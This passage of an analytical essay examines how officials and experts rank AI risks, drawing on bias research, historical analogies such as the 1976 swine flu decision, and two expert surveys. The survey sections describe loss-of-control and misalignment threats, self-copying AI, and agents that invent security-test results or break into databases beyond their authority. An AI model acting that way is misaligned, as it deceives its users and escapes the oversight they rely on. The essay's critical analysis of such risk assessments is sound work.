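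A cascade could start from a present harm, such as one widely shared case of a child in a fake sexual image, or from a warning of catastrophe, such as a researcher's resignation letter about extinction. Cascades are hard to identify while they are happening because people also repeat warnings that are true. The wave of official statements in September 2026 followed real break-ins by AI agents, so its speed alone is not evidence of a cascade. Better evidence would be that officials voiced more alarm in public than they felt in private.

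In *The Tragedy of the Uncommons* (2016), the legal scholar Jonathan Wiener argued that governments neglect rare catastrophes for three reasons. People can't recall an example, very large death tolls numb them, and the threat of punishment does little to deter those responsible, because a large enough disaster may destroy the courts that would punish them. Societies learn to manage familiar dangers by trial and error, but they can't do this with a disaster that allows no second attempt. Wiener saw this inability to learn, rather than uncertainty, as the best reason for precaution. He also expected experts to worry more than the public about such risks, whereas the public often worries more about familiar dangers.

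Kuran and Sunstein's account and Wiener's can both be right about AI at different times. Before 2026, loss of control fitted Wiener's description well. The Hugging Face breach then gave officials an example they could recall, though it was far milder than a catastrophic loss of control. Recalling it might lead them to take the catastrophe more seriously, or to imagine it as a slightly larger break-in.

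### Do warnings of AI catastrophe distract from present harms?

Critics of extinction warnings often claim that they draw attention away from harms AI is already causing. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how to assess extreme risks, discusses a *Nature* editorial that took this view. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) breaks the claim into two steps. Talk of extinction would have to cause something, such as more hype and investment, and that effect would then have to reduce action on present harms. The first step is doubtful, since ChatGPT could have caused both the investment and the fear of extinction.

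Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested a version of the claim on individuals. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total:

- Study 1, in February, had 3,000 Americans.
- Study 2, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons.
- Study 3, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

One group of participants read five headlines, with opening text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about immediate harms, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times* so that the texts would differ only in subject matter. Participants then judged whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant the impact would be. The researchers registered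 69 hypotheses in advance and adjusted the results for the number of tests.

The catastrophe headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in Study 1 and 0.25 in Study 3. The increase on a ten-point scale in Study 3 was 0.31 points, which was not statistically significant after adjustment.

The effects on immediate harms were smaller and less consistent:

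| Rating of immediate harms | Study | Scale | Change | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | 1 | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | 3 | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Likelihood | 2 | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Likelihood | 3 | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
| Impact | 2 | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Impact | 3 | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

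If catastrophe stories distracted people, most of these changes should be negative, but only one is. Its p-value is just above the usual 0.05 threshold, and it is larger than most of the other effects. But Study 3, which was bigger, did not replicate it. The reported figures imply that the Study 3 result is compatible with anything from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. The simple average of the two impact results is a fall of roughly 0.16 points out of ten. A small distraction effect is therefore still possible, but a large one after reading five headlines is unlikely.

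The participants also considered immediate harms much more likely than existential ones, yet expected both to have about the same impact. Taken literally, their ratings mean that they saw a catastrophe for humanity as about as significant as biased decisions or misinformation. The ten-point scale may be part of the reason, since people who give misinformation an eight can rate extinction only two points higher. The British register has the same problem, because its top impact score covers both a thousand deaths and a million.

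The more serious limitation for policy is that participants did not have to choose between the harms. They could raise their concern about both, but a treasury cannot spend the same £100 million on both. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, accepts that the result counts against distraction in individuals, but considers the effect on institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention an open question. It also cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. Such an effect is most plausible for parliamentary time, because the time a committee spends on a hearing about extinction is not available for one about biased hiring.

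### Politicians and policy professionals

*Nonrepresentative Representatives* (Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues, 2017) compared serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel with other citizens on decision tasks. Although politicians make consequential decisions for a living, they did no better than the other citizens and sometimes did worse. They were more inclined to keep investing in a failing project because of what they had already spent, and more attached to a policy when the researchers presented it as the status quo.

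Attitudes to risk also depend strongly on wording. In the classic test of this framing effect, a disease threatens 600 people. Most people prefer a programme that saves 200 for certain to one with a one-third chance of saving everyone, but most choose the gamble when the first programme is described as letting 400 die. Pacific Standard's *Politicians Really Aren't Better Decision Makers* reports on a study that compared Canadian members of Parliament with 515 citizens. Both groups showed a framing effect, and it was larger among the MPs.

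Sheheryar Banuri, Stefan Dercon and Varun Gauri found similar weaknesses in officials when they tested staff of the World Bank and Britain's Department for International Development for *Biased Policy Professionals* (2019). Framing and money already spent influenced the staff's decisions, and they misread data when the correct answer conflicted with their political views. In a further experiment, discussion with colleagues seemed to reduce some of these errors.

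Researchers disagree about how much leaders differ from everyone else. *In a league of their own*, a chapter on politicians' judgment, lists the work of Sheffer and colleagues among studies that find mostly similarities, but also cites some that find mostly differences and some with mixed results. The broadest evidence is probably Joshua Kertzer's 2022 analysis of 162 pairs of experimental results from elites and the public. He concluded that political scientists had exaggerated how differently the two groups make decisions. It is therefore reasonable to expect ministers to use the same shortcuts as other people, though not necessarily to the same degree.

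These experiments are still only indirect evidence about AI. Sunk costs, framing and attachment to the status quo are different from availability, and an official could be prone to all three without overrating memorable dangers. Attachment to the status quo may be the most relevant to risk registers, since it would make officials slow to move AI out of the chronic category.

Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) surveyed local policymakers in the United States about AI in 2022 and again in 2023, after the release of ChatGPT. Respondents expected harms such as surveillance, misinformation and political polarisation, and many felt poorly prepared to make decisions about AI. The survey records opinions at two points in time, so it can't separate the effect of vivid news from that of better information.

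None of the experiments described here tested how ministers rank catastrophic AI risks against present harms. A direct test would randomly assign officials to read either a vivid account of an AI incident or a dry summary with the same facts, then have them divide a fixed budget between the two kinds of risk. If the groups divided it differently, availability would be the likely reason, because both would have had the same evidence.

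### Incentives and the defence of shortcuts

A government can judge the risk of a catastrophe correctly and still neglect it. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American disaster spending with presidential election results. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not on preparedness, even though Healy and Malhotra estimated that a dollar spent on preparedness saved about $15 in later damage.

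The incentive to prepare is even weaker for AI catastrophe. If event B has a 0.1% chance of happening in a five-year term, 999 out of 1,000 governments will finish their term without it whether or not they prepared, so voters will see no difference. Fraud victims will know if they got their money back, so a minister with perfect estimates of both risks could still put fraud first.

Better probability estimates should change a minister's decisions if the minister is misjudging risks, but not if the minister is responding to voters. Healy and Malhotra's finding can't be the whole explanation, though, since Britain's October 2026 package gave most of its new AI security money to preventing or preparing for severe harms. Voters may also reward visible action once a danger is in the news, even if no disaster has happened.

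The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer objects to treating shortcuts as errors. He argues that simple rules can beat elaborate calculation when data are scarce and the future is uncertain, because complex models fit chance patterns in past data. He often cites the rule of dividing money equally among the available investments. Finance researchers tested 14 more sophisticated methods against this rule, and none consistently did better on new data.

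Gigerenzer and two colleagues also challenged the letter experiment. Tversky and Kahneman used only consonants that are more common as the third letter of a word than as the first, but most consonants are more common as the first. Someone who always answered "first" would therefore be wrong about every consonant in the experiment despite being right about most consonants. When Gigerenzer's group tested a wider range of letters, availability did not predict people's answers well.

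This defence has some force for AI, where any calculation of expected loss depends on a probability that nobody can check. But Gigerenzer judges a rule by whether it suits the environment in which people use it. Ranking harms by remembered cases suits fraud, which happens constantly and leaves records, but it suits a first catastrophe very badly, because people will have no cases to remember until it is too late to prevent it.

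## Historical and textual studies of reasoning by analogy

When a danger has no precedent, officials can compare it with a past case from another field. A minister who compares AI with nuclear weapons brings decades of treaties, inspections and near misses into the discussion. The most detailed studies of how such comparisons affect decisions are about war and disease.

### What an analogy contributes to a decision

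In *Analogies at War* (1992), the political scientist Yuen Foong Khong studied the American decisions of 1965 to bomb North Vietnam and send combat troops to the South. He argued that policymakers use an analogy to define the problem, assess the stakes and find a remedy, and then to judge the remedy's chances of success, its morality and its dangers.

President Johnson's advisers often compared Vietnam with Korea in 1950. The comparison implied that North Vietnam was a foreign aggressor rather than one side in a civil war. The stakes were high because the advisers had concluded from the concessions to Hitler at Munich in 1938 that a successful aggressor would try again. The comparison also suggested that American force was the remedy and would probably work, because it had saved South Korea. The main danger was that China would intervene, as it had in Korea when American troops approached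 its border.

Sceptics reply that leaders choose a policy first and then look for a historical parallel to sell it. Khong's best answer is that the Korean analogy explains which kind of war Johnson chose. He preferred gradual bombing to the heavier attacks that his military chiefs wanted, which fits a fear that China would intervene again, as it had in Korea. The Munich analogy would have worked just as well in a speech, but it gives no reason for restraint. Officials also compared Vietnam with Korea in private, when they had no public to persuade. The argument is good but not conclusive, since Johnson may also have limited the war to protect his domestic programme from the cost of a larger one.

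One senior official, George Ball, objected in a 1964 memorandum that South Korea had a stable government and had faced an open invasion, and that neither was true of South Vietnam. Richard Neustadt and Ernest May turned this kind of objection into a routine in *Thinking in Time* (1986). Officials first separate what they know from what is unclear and what they presume. They then list how the present case resembles and differs from each past case that comes to mind. Finally, they ask what new facts would change their presumptions. Neustadt and May call this "Alexander's question", after a doctor who asked it in 1976.

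### The swine flu decision of 1976

In January 1976 influenza spread among army recruits at Fort Dix, New Jersey. On 12 February the federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) identified a swine flu virus in four cases, one of them fatal. *The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) gives the total as one death, thirteen sick men and up to 500 recruits infected. Investigators looked for human-to-human cases elsewhere in the United States and abroad, and found none.

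Experts linked this type of virus to the pandemic of 1918, which killed some 20 million people, about 500,000 of them American. Many of the dead were healthy young adults, like the recruits. But officials got their sense of the odds from 1957 and 1968, when pandemics had followed the appearance of new strains, rather than from 1918. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading influenza specialist, had just argued in the *New York Times* that pandemics came every eleven years, based on three dates. *Swine Influenza A Outbreak, Fort Dix, New Jersey, 1976* (Gaydos, Top and colleagues, 2006) also names the severity of 1918 and the supposed cycle as the two sources of concern.

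Officials also took the remedy from 1957 and 1968, because the government had done badly at vaccinating people before those pandemics arrived. They were therefore combining the stakes of the worst pandemic on record with the odds and remedy of much milder ones. Listing the similarities and differences would have exposed this. The virus was related to the 1918 virus, and people under 50 had no immunity to it. But doctors now had antibiotics for the pneumonia that had killed many of the 1918 victims, and swine flu had been mild when it last circulated in people in the 1920s.

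When the CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March, most members privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, according to the chapter *Sencer Decides*, while Kilbourne thought one very likely. Nobody argued for a number at the meeting, because the members considered their estimates personal judgment rather than science. They gave the figures to Neustadt and Fineberg only after no pandemic had occurred, so hindsight may have lowered them.

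David Sencer, the CDC's director, then wrote the memorandum that went to President Ford. He listed the 1918 death toll among the facts and called a swine flu epidemic a "strong possibility", without giving a percentage. He presented four options and recommended the most ambitious, offering vaccine to all 213 million Americans at a cost of $134 million.

The choice of analogy mattered more than the unspoken disagreement about probability. The memorandum gave the 1918 death rate as more than 400 per 100,000 people, which would mean about 850,000 deaths in the population of 1976. A common estimate for the 1968 pandemic is 34,000 American deaths, a twenty-fifth as many. At a 2% chance of a pandemic, the expected loss is 17,000 deaths based on 1918 and 680 based on 1968. Raising the chance to 20% multiplies either figure by only ten. Few of the advisers expected a virus as severe as the one in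 1918, but none felt able to rule it out.

One committee member, Reuel Stallones, later explained the decision with a four-cell matrix. He argued that public health suffers avoidable harm only if there is a pandemic and no programme, so the government should have a programme. This reasoning ignores the probability of a pandemic and treats vaccinating a whole country against a disease that never arrives as harmless.

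Ford announced the campaign in March and vaccination began in October. The authorities stopped vaccinating after ten weeks, when early data suggested that Guillain-Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis, was about seven times as common among vaccinated people (*Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza*). More than 40 million people had received the vaccine, and the swine flu never reappeared.

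This outcome does not prove that the decision was wrong. If the chance of a pandemic was 10%, nine out of ten such programmes would have ended without one. In their closing *Reflections*, Neustadt and Fineberg criticise Sencer for presenting two decisions, whether to make the vaccine and whether to inject it, as one choice, "go or no go". Manufacturers had to order eggs within two weeks to make the vaccine in time, but nobody had to decide by then whether to inject it. Russell Alexander, a public health professor on the committee, had asked what evidence would make the government stop and stockpile the vaccine instead, and nobody answered him.

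The case against waiting was serious. Immunity takes two weeks to develop, and Sencer's staff thought air travel would spread the virus faster than clinics could respond. Thirty years later, in *Influenza Pandemics of the 20th Century*, Kilbourne still defended immediate vaccination as the choice best supported by the science in an unprecedented situation.

It is also uncertain how much the memory of 1918 influenced the decision. Neustadt and Fineberg think the government would have taken some action in any case. A colleague had warned Sencer how it would look if people died while the vaccine sat in a refrigerator, and officials could have had that fear without thinking of 1918. The memory of 1918 probably did more to make vaccinating every American seem proportionate than to make officials act at all.

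### Five analogies for AI

In *AI is Like…* (Institute for Law & AI, 2023), Matthijs Maas collected 55 analogies for AI and the policy questions each one emphasises. Calling AI a "black box" raises questions of accountability, for example, while calling it a product suggests that existing safety rules are enough. Maas thinks an analogy is only more or less suitable for a given purpose, and that the danger is in adopting one without noticing the alternatives.

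The table compares five common analogies. The last column gives an important difference for each, as Neustadt and May would require.

| AI is like | Harm it puts first | Institution it recommends | An important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Catastrophe through war, proliferation or loss of control | International inspectors, arms treaties, control of key materials | People can copy software, and inspectors can't easily detect it |
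| Pandemics | Catastrophe that spreads across borders | Surveillance, early warning and emergency response | A natural virus has no developer whom a regulator could inspect first |
| Aviation | Accidents, including small ones | A licensing authority and compulsory investigation of incidents | Aviation became safer by learning from crashes |
| Social media | Present harms such as disinformation and abuse | A platform regulator, or liability for content | AI agents can do damage without showing anyone any content |
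| Electricity | Unequal access and lost jobs | Public investment, retraining and ordinary sector regulators | Electricity does not pursue goals |

A ministry will therefore tend to rank present harms first if it starts by comparing AI to social media or electricity, and catastrophe first if it starts with nuclear weapons or pandemics, before it has looked at any evidence about AI. Aviation is the most neutral of the five analogies, because the same investigators handle minor faults and fatal crashes.

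Researchers have examined the nuclear comparison most closely. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from it. These works usually compare AI and nuclear technology because both have civilian and military uses, matter to the balance of power, and could do harm on a global scale. Many discuss an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites, but most of those also stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its own rules, private companies lead AI development, and governments have no shared view of the danger like the one that followed Hiroshima.

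Some of the works propose controlling advanced chips the way governments control uranium. The comparison partly holds, because chips are physical and few companies make them. But chips give off no radiation for an inspector to detect, and once a developer releases a trained model, anyone can copy it.

Hatz argues that an analogy can be useful even when the two cases are not very alike. In 1946 the United States proposed international control of atomic energy under the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it as an attempt to preserve American dominance. An AI treaty that would lock in one country's lead could fail for the same reason. Still, governments once seriously discussed giving up control of a decisive technology, so an equally radical proposal for AI is not absurd.

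This is a fair defence of the research, which sets out the differences at length, but it is less convincing for political debate, where people usually make the comparison without mentioning those differences. Some recent academic work also readily treats nuclear policy as a model. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) calls it a "satisfactory template" for controlling military AI, although the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons expired in February 2026.

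*The Digital Gorilla* (2026) describes a wider "analogy trap", in which policymakers keep switching between incompatible comparisons. They treat AI as a product and apply liability law, then as infrastructure that needs safety rules, then as a platform. Switching has an advantage, since liability law may suit a faulty hiring tool and safety rules may suit a runaway system. The trap is more serious when a government has to rank the harms, because the comparison it is using will make some of them seem more important.

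### How officials use and refuse analogies

At a US Senate hearing in May 2023, Josh Hawley asked whether AI would be more like the printing press or the atom bomb. Richard Blumenthal compared it with social media, where he thought Congress had failed to act in time. The two senators later sponsored the same bill on advanced AI, so different analogies do not always lead to different policies.

Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, used several analogies in a speech on 26 October 2023. He compared AI's benefits with the coming of electricity and quoted a statement by AI experts that ranked the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. He also proposed an expert panel inspired by the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, so, as in 1976, the remedy was based on a different precedent from the ones used to describe the stakes.

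In October 2025, Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, raised the possibility of AI systems escaping human control but rejected the comparison with films. "I am not forecasting Hollywood movie scenarios," he said, in a passage that the House of Lords Library quotes. He added that AI "may never 'mean' us harm" but that ignoring its potential to cause harm would be reckless. The distinction is useful because films usually give the machine a motive like hatred or ambition, and a system could escape control without either. Insurance Journal's *UK Spy Chief Warns of AI Danger, Though Not Disaster-Movie Doom* (2025) still mentions films in its headline and describes a film series about a self-aware system that tries to wipe out humanity.

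The European Parliamentary Research Service (2021) complained that the term "AI" can cover anything from thermostats to "terminators". Two officials may therefore seem to disagree about how dangerous AI is when they are talking about different machines.

Speeches like these are weak evidence that analogies drive decisions. Sunak's government had funded its AI taskforce months before he spoke, so the speech cannot have caused that decision. Khong's test is whether an analogy explains the particular option a government chose. The nuclear comparison explains little by that test, since the AI Safety Institute that Britain launched a week after the speech had none of a nuclear inspectorate's legal powers. The climate comparison explains more, since governments commissioned a regular scientific assessment, the *International AI Safety Report*, which resembles the climate panel's reports in form.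 But officials may have wanted such a report before they thought of the comparison, and only their private papers would show which came first.

### Experiments on metaphors

Experiments can establish whether a metaphor comes before a policy preference, because the researcher chooses the metaphor. In 2011 Paul Thibodeau and Lera Boroditsky gave people a short text about rising crime in a fictional city. One version described crime as a beast and the other as a virus, but both gave the same statistics. About three-quarters of those who read about a beast proposed more policing or punishment, compared with just over half of those who read about a virus. Hardly anyone named the metaphor as an influence. But as Maas points out, a majority favoured policing or punishment under either metaphor.

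Gerard Steen and two colleagues repeated the test in four experiments in 2014. They added a version with no metaphor, and in two of the experiments they also asked people for their preferences before showing them the text. They found no effect of the metaphor, but reading about crime made people favour enforcement more, whichever version they saw. Thibodeau and Boroditsky replied in 2015 that public opinion on the listed measures had shifted, and they found an effect again when they revised the options. The metaphor's influence is probably small, since it depends so much on the answers offered.

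The closest test for AI concerns wording rather than historical comparison. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) had 718 Americans read several pages about language models or recommendation systems. Half the texts used human terms, such as how models "think", and half described the same facts without them. The researchers compared changes in opinion on 13 measures using Bayes factors, which express how much better the data fit one hypothesis than another. With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 measures, including concern about losing control of AI, and was inconclusive on the other.

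Another 97 people read articles about AI catastrophe, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. Afterwards they took a much less favourable view of AI's effect on society and had less confidence in safety testing. The second result is less reliable because the questions about testing were different before and after the reading. The result on loss of control, the subject closest to the articles, was inconclusive. The articles also contained many other arguments, so the experiment can't isolate the effect of the nuclear comparison. Hou and colleagues conclude that the substance of a text probably matters more than its style. "AI is like nuclear weapons" makes a claim about how much damage AI could do, so a historical analogy is partly substance and could move opinion more than a choice of verbs does.

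## Expert surveys that rank AI risks

Two expert surveys have compared several AI risks. One was an international study led from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and the other was an Australian assessment that used the British government's scoring method.

### The MIT-led study

Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 experts from 37 countries in a Delphi study, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited them by emailing people in a database they had compiled, asking participants to suggest colleagues, approaching professional networks and publishing a sign-up form open to anyone. Each expert needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial publications on AI governance and risk. Of those who gave their type of employer, 45% worked at universities and 5% in government.

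The experts first answered in September 2025. They could revise their answers in October and November, after seeing the group's anonymous comments and charts of its ratings. Of the 272 experts, 214 finished all three rounds.

For each of 24 risks, they divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm that AI might cause by September 2030. The scale covered ten kinds of harm, including these three:

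| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligible | Minor injuries at most | Under $10,000 | Minor violations at most |
| Minor | Serious injuries, no deaths | $10,000–$1 million | Election interference |
| Substantial | 1–99 casualties | $1–100 million | Systematic voter suppression |
| Severe | Up to 1 million deaths | $100 million–$10 billion | Authoritarian takeover |
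| Catastrophic | Over 1 million deaths | Over $100 billion | Global democratic collapse |

Experts rated each risk under two scenarios. Under "business as usual", governments and organisations keep their existing practices but add no safeguards specific to AI. Under "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks.

Under business as usual, the experts on average gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. With mitigations, five risks stayed above 10% and none fell below 5%. The table lists the five risks with the highest average severity, followed by three others. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reported the business-as-usual figure for environmental harm.

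| Risk | Mean severity (1–5) | Catastrophe, business as usual | Catastrophe, with mitigations | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% | 120 |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% | 68 |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% | 84 |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% | 80 |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | Under 10% | 71 |
| Environmental harm | Lower | 17% | 12% | 34 |
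| AI misalignment | Lower | About 17% | 9% | 125 |
| Inequality and unemployment | Lower | Over 10% | 11% | 66 |

Loss of control has no row of its own. It falls partly under misalignment, in which AI pursues goals that conflict with human ones, and partly under dangerous capabilities, which include an AI system's ability to spread copies of itself.

The published results don't compare the three rounds, so readers can't tell whether seeing other experts' answers changed anyone's mind. The survey form also carried each expert's earlier answers forward, so someone who left a rating unchanged may have been sure of it or short of time.

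### How firm the order is

The top five risks differ in mean severity by only 0.05 points. Mean severity is also an odd measure because it treats every step on the scale as equal. A risk certain to do "substantial" harm scores 3, as does one with an even chance of being negligible or catastrophic. For physical harm, the first would cause at most 99 casualties, while the second could kill millions.

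Ranking by the chance of catastrophe gives a different order. False information drops below environmental harm and misalignment, neither of which is in the top five for severity. But the 95% confidence intervals overlap widely, at 17–26% for dangerous capabilities, 12–25% for power centralisation and 12–22% for competitive dynamics. These intervals measure how much the averages might change with another group of similar experts, not how accurate the experts are.

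Each expert rated only the risks they said they knew about, so 34 people rated environmental harm and a mostly different group of 120 rated dangerous capabilities. A gap between two risks' ratings could arise because one group was more pessimistic than the other. As a partial check, Saeri and colleagues asked everyone to pick the three risks that worried them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 27%, ahead of power centralisation with 24%. Overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity.

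A treasury has to choose between measures, so it may find the mitigation figures more useful than the ranking. The experts expected mitigations to cut the chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics (races between developers or states) by more than half, and from environmental harm by less than a third. But the survey described the mitigations in a single sentence, so each expert may have imagined different policies, and nobody estimated what they would cost.

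### What counts as a catastrophe

MIT FutureTech, which ran the study, told experts to use the highest severity level when several kinds of harm applied. An outcome therefore counted as catastrophic if it reached the top level in at least one of the ten areas.

Some of these thresholds are much easier to reach than others. If a loss of $100 billion is as bad as a million deaths, each death is valued at $100,000. American regulators usually value preventing a death at more than $10 million, which makes $100 billion equivalent to fewer than 10,000 deaths. Saeri and colleagues concede that the levels may not be equally severe across kinds of harm, and suggest that permanent authoritarian rule might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million.

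The question also covered harm "over the next 5 years", which could mean one disaster or the sum of many small losses. The FBI counted $20.9 billion in reported losses from internet crime in 2025, most of it with no known link to AI. If losses stayed the same for five years, they would total $104.5 billion, so ordinary crime in one country would pass the catastrophic threshold. At least one expert thought in annual totals, writing that pragmatic measures would struggle to keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year, which adds up to $100 billion over five years.

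Job losses could reach that level even faster. If AI put two million people out of work for a year and each lost $50,000 in pay, the total loss would be $100 billion. Environmental harm is more puzzling, because the top level in that column is the devastation of a continent. It is hard to see how data centres could cause that by 2030, so some of the experts may have been thinking of financial losses instead.

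Another expert asked whether harm should be measured in absolute terms or relative to a world without AI. The expert gave the example of a formula that overestimates how well some patients' kidneys work, which can keep them from getting a transplant. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that those patients' insurers would not cover, so they might be no better off without the formula.

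The definition largely removes the contrast between present harms and catastrophic risks. Environmental damage and unequal gains from AI are already happening, and both are in the group that stays above 10% with mitigations. A minister can cite the study equally well to justify funding retraining or a laboratory that tests advanced models. The results would have been far more useful for choosing between the two if respondents had been asked separately for the chance that each risk causes a million deaths.

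The wide definition also weakens the main policy argument. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* argues that most established frameworks would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe in five years as "intolerable" and require action. It cites dam-safety guidelines from two American agencies in support. Those guidelines are mainly about people dying when a dam fails, and it is a stretch to apply them to $100 billion of accumulated fraud or lost wages.

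### The Australian assessment

In August 2025, the charity Good Ancestors published the Australian AI Legislation Stress Test, a survey in which 64 experts in AI, public policy, security and law assessed five threats to Australia. The charity's *Horizon 2* (2025), a submission to the Department of Home Affairs, gives the results. The threats included "unreliable" and "unauthorised" AI agents. An unreliable agent fails at the task its user set, for example by inventing the results of a security test. An unauthorised agent is competent but exceeds its authority, for example by breaking into a database while doing market research.

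| Threat | Likely to do moderate harm or worse within five years | High impact if it happens | Catastrophic impact if it happens | Government measures inadequate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unreliable agents | 71% | 48% | Not given | 78% |
| Misuse of open-weight models | 52% | 67% | 17% | 86% |
| Unauthorised agents | 47% | 43% | 9% | 80% |
| Access to dangerous capabilities | 33% | 77% | 42% | 84% |
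| Loss of control | 18% | 74% | 54% | 93% |

The figures are shares of experts. "Likely" means a chance of at least 55%. "High impact" means more than 40 deaths or over A$200 million in costs, and "catastrophic" means more than 1,000 deaths or over A$20 billion. An event that killed 1,001 people would be catastrophic in this survey but only severe in the MIT-led one.

*AI's national‑security risks are falling through the gaps* (2025), an article in The Strategist by the survey team, reports that the experts' top priority was access to dangerous capabilities, such as help with building biological weapons. The experts put its likelihood at 40–50% and its impact at 201–1,000 deaths or A$2–20 billion a year. They rated loss of control less likely, at 10–20%, but gave it a median impact of "catastrophic". The team considered loss of control comparable to a pandemic in the British assessment.

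The Australian team did not class AI as a chronic risk, so they could produce the acute scores that the British register lacks. They described each threat as something that could happen within five years and set a minimum level of harm for the experts to score.

The Australian scores are still not quite equivalent to British ones, because British officials estimate the likelihood of one specific worst-case scenario. The Australian figure of 10–20% for loss of control is the chance of at least moderate harm, which starts at ten deaths or just over A$20 million in costs. An escaped system that hurt nobody but cost Australian companies A$21 million to remove would count. If half of the events causing at least moderate harm were catastrophic, the chance of a catastrophic one would be 5–10%.

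The time periods also differ, since Britain assesses malicious acts over two years. If the risk of misuse is constant, a 45% chance over five years equals about a 21% chance over two, which lowers its British likelihood score from 5 to 4.

The survey's five threats don't include fraud, discrimination or job loss, so it can't show whether experts would put catastrophe ahead of those harms. But even among the five, the ranking depends on whether they are ordered by likelihood or by severity. The threat that the most experts thought likely was unreliable agents, the most mundane of the five, while the one that the most experts thought would be catastrophic was loss of control.

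### How averaging can decide a ranking

Suppose nine experts give an AI disaster a 0.1% chance and the tenth gives it 20%. The mean is 2.09%, while the median, or middle answer, is 0.1%. Another method takes the geometric mean of odds, where odds are the chance that something will happen divided by the chance that it won't. A probability of 20% becomes odds of 0.25, and 0.1% becomes about 0.001. Multiplying the ten odds together and taking the tenth root gives odds equivalent to a probability of about 0.17%.

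If all ten experts gave an equally damaging flood a 1% chance, the AI disaster would rank above the flood using the mean and below it using either of the other methods. On the British matrix, the AI disaster would score 3 for likelihood using the mean and 1 using the other two methods.

The mean makes sense if officials have no idea which expert is right and give each a one in ten chance. It also preserves a warning that the other nine may have missed. But a single mistake can dominate it: if the tenth expert had meant to type 0.2%, the true mean would be 0.11%. The median is safe from such mistakes, but it can hide serious disagreement, since it would still be 0.1% if four of the ten experts said 90%. The geometric mean of odds uses every answer and gives less weight to one very high estimate, but a single answer of 0% makes the result zero. Officials would do better to look at all the individual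 answers before choosing a method.

Saeri and colleagues averaged the experts' estimates, and they report that experts disagreed sharply about how likely catastrophic outcomes were. If 24 people on a panel of 120 said 75% and the other 96 said 8%, the mean would be 21.4%, with a confidence interval of about 17–26%. That is almost exactly the study's result for dangerous capabilities, even though four-fifths of this hypothetical panel answered below 10%. The real answers may be spread quite differently, and anyone can check because the data are public. Still, the finding about 18 of 24 risks describes the panel's average, and most of the experts may have given lower figures.

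The Australian team reported medians, so a few very worried experts could not have produced its 10–20% for loss of control.

### Who the experts are

People who think an AI catastrophe is implausible have little reason to spend two years working on the subject, and even less to fill in a long survey about it three times. Saeri and colleagues could track responses for two of their recruitment methods, and 163 of the 826 people invited through those methods took part. They acknowledge that volunteers may be more worried than other experts, especially about their own specialities.

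A modest difference in willingness to respond could greatly change a survey's mean estimate. Suppose that 10% of qualified people would give an AI disaster a 20% chance and the rest would give it 0.1%. If the worried ones are three times as likely to respond, they make up a quarter of respondents, and the mean rises from 2.09% to about 5.1% while the median stays at 0.1%.

Good Ancestors also had a stake in its survey's results, which it used to call for an Australian AI Act and a national AI safety institute. The experts may still be right, but the charity's survey covered only threats that suited its case for new laws. The two surveys are also not fully independent. Greg Sadler, the first author of the Australian one, co-authored the MIT-led paper, and many of that paper's co-authors served on its panel.

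Generalists with good forecasting records tend to give lower probabilities than specialists, as they did in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Saeri and colleagues chose specialists because most generalists lack the knowledge to tell 24 technical risks apart. That knowledge is a good reason to trust specialists on how a risk might unfold, but a weaker reason to trust their probabilities.

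The paper describes its results as broadly consistent, within a factor of ten, with those of forecasting platforms, citing a question about whether AI will cause 1,000 deaths or $200 billion in losses. A thousand deaths is a far lower threshold than a million, so the agreement is only weak support for the paper's results. Participants in forecasting tournaments gave much lower probabilities, between 0.01% and 0.35% by 2030, but for an event that kills more than 800 million people.

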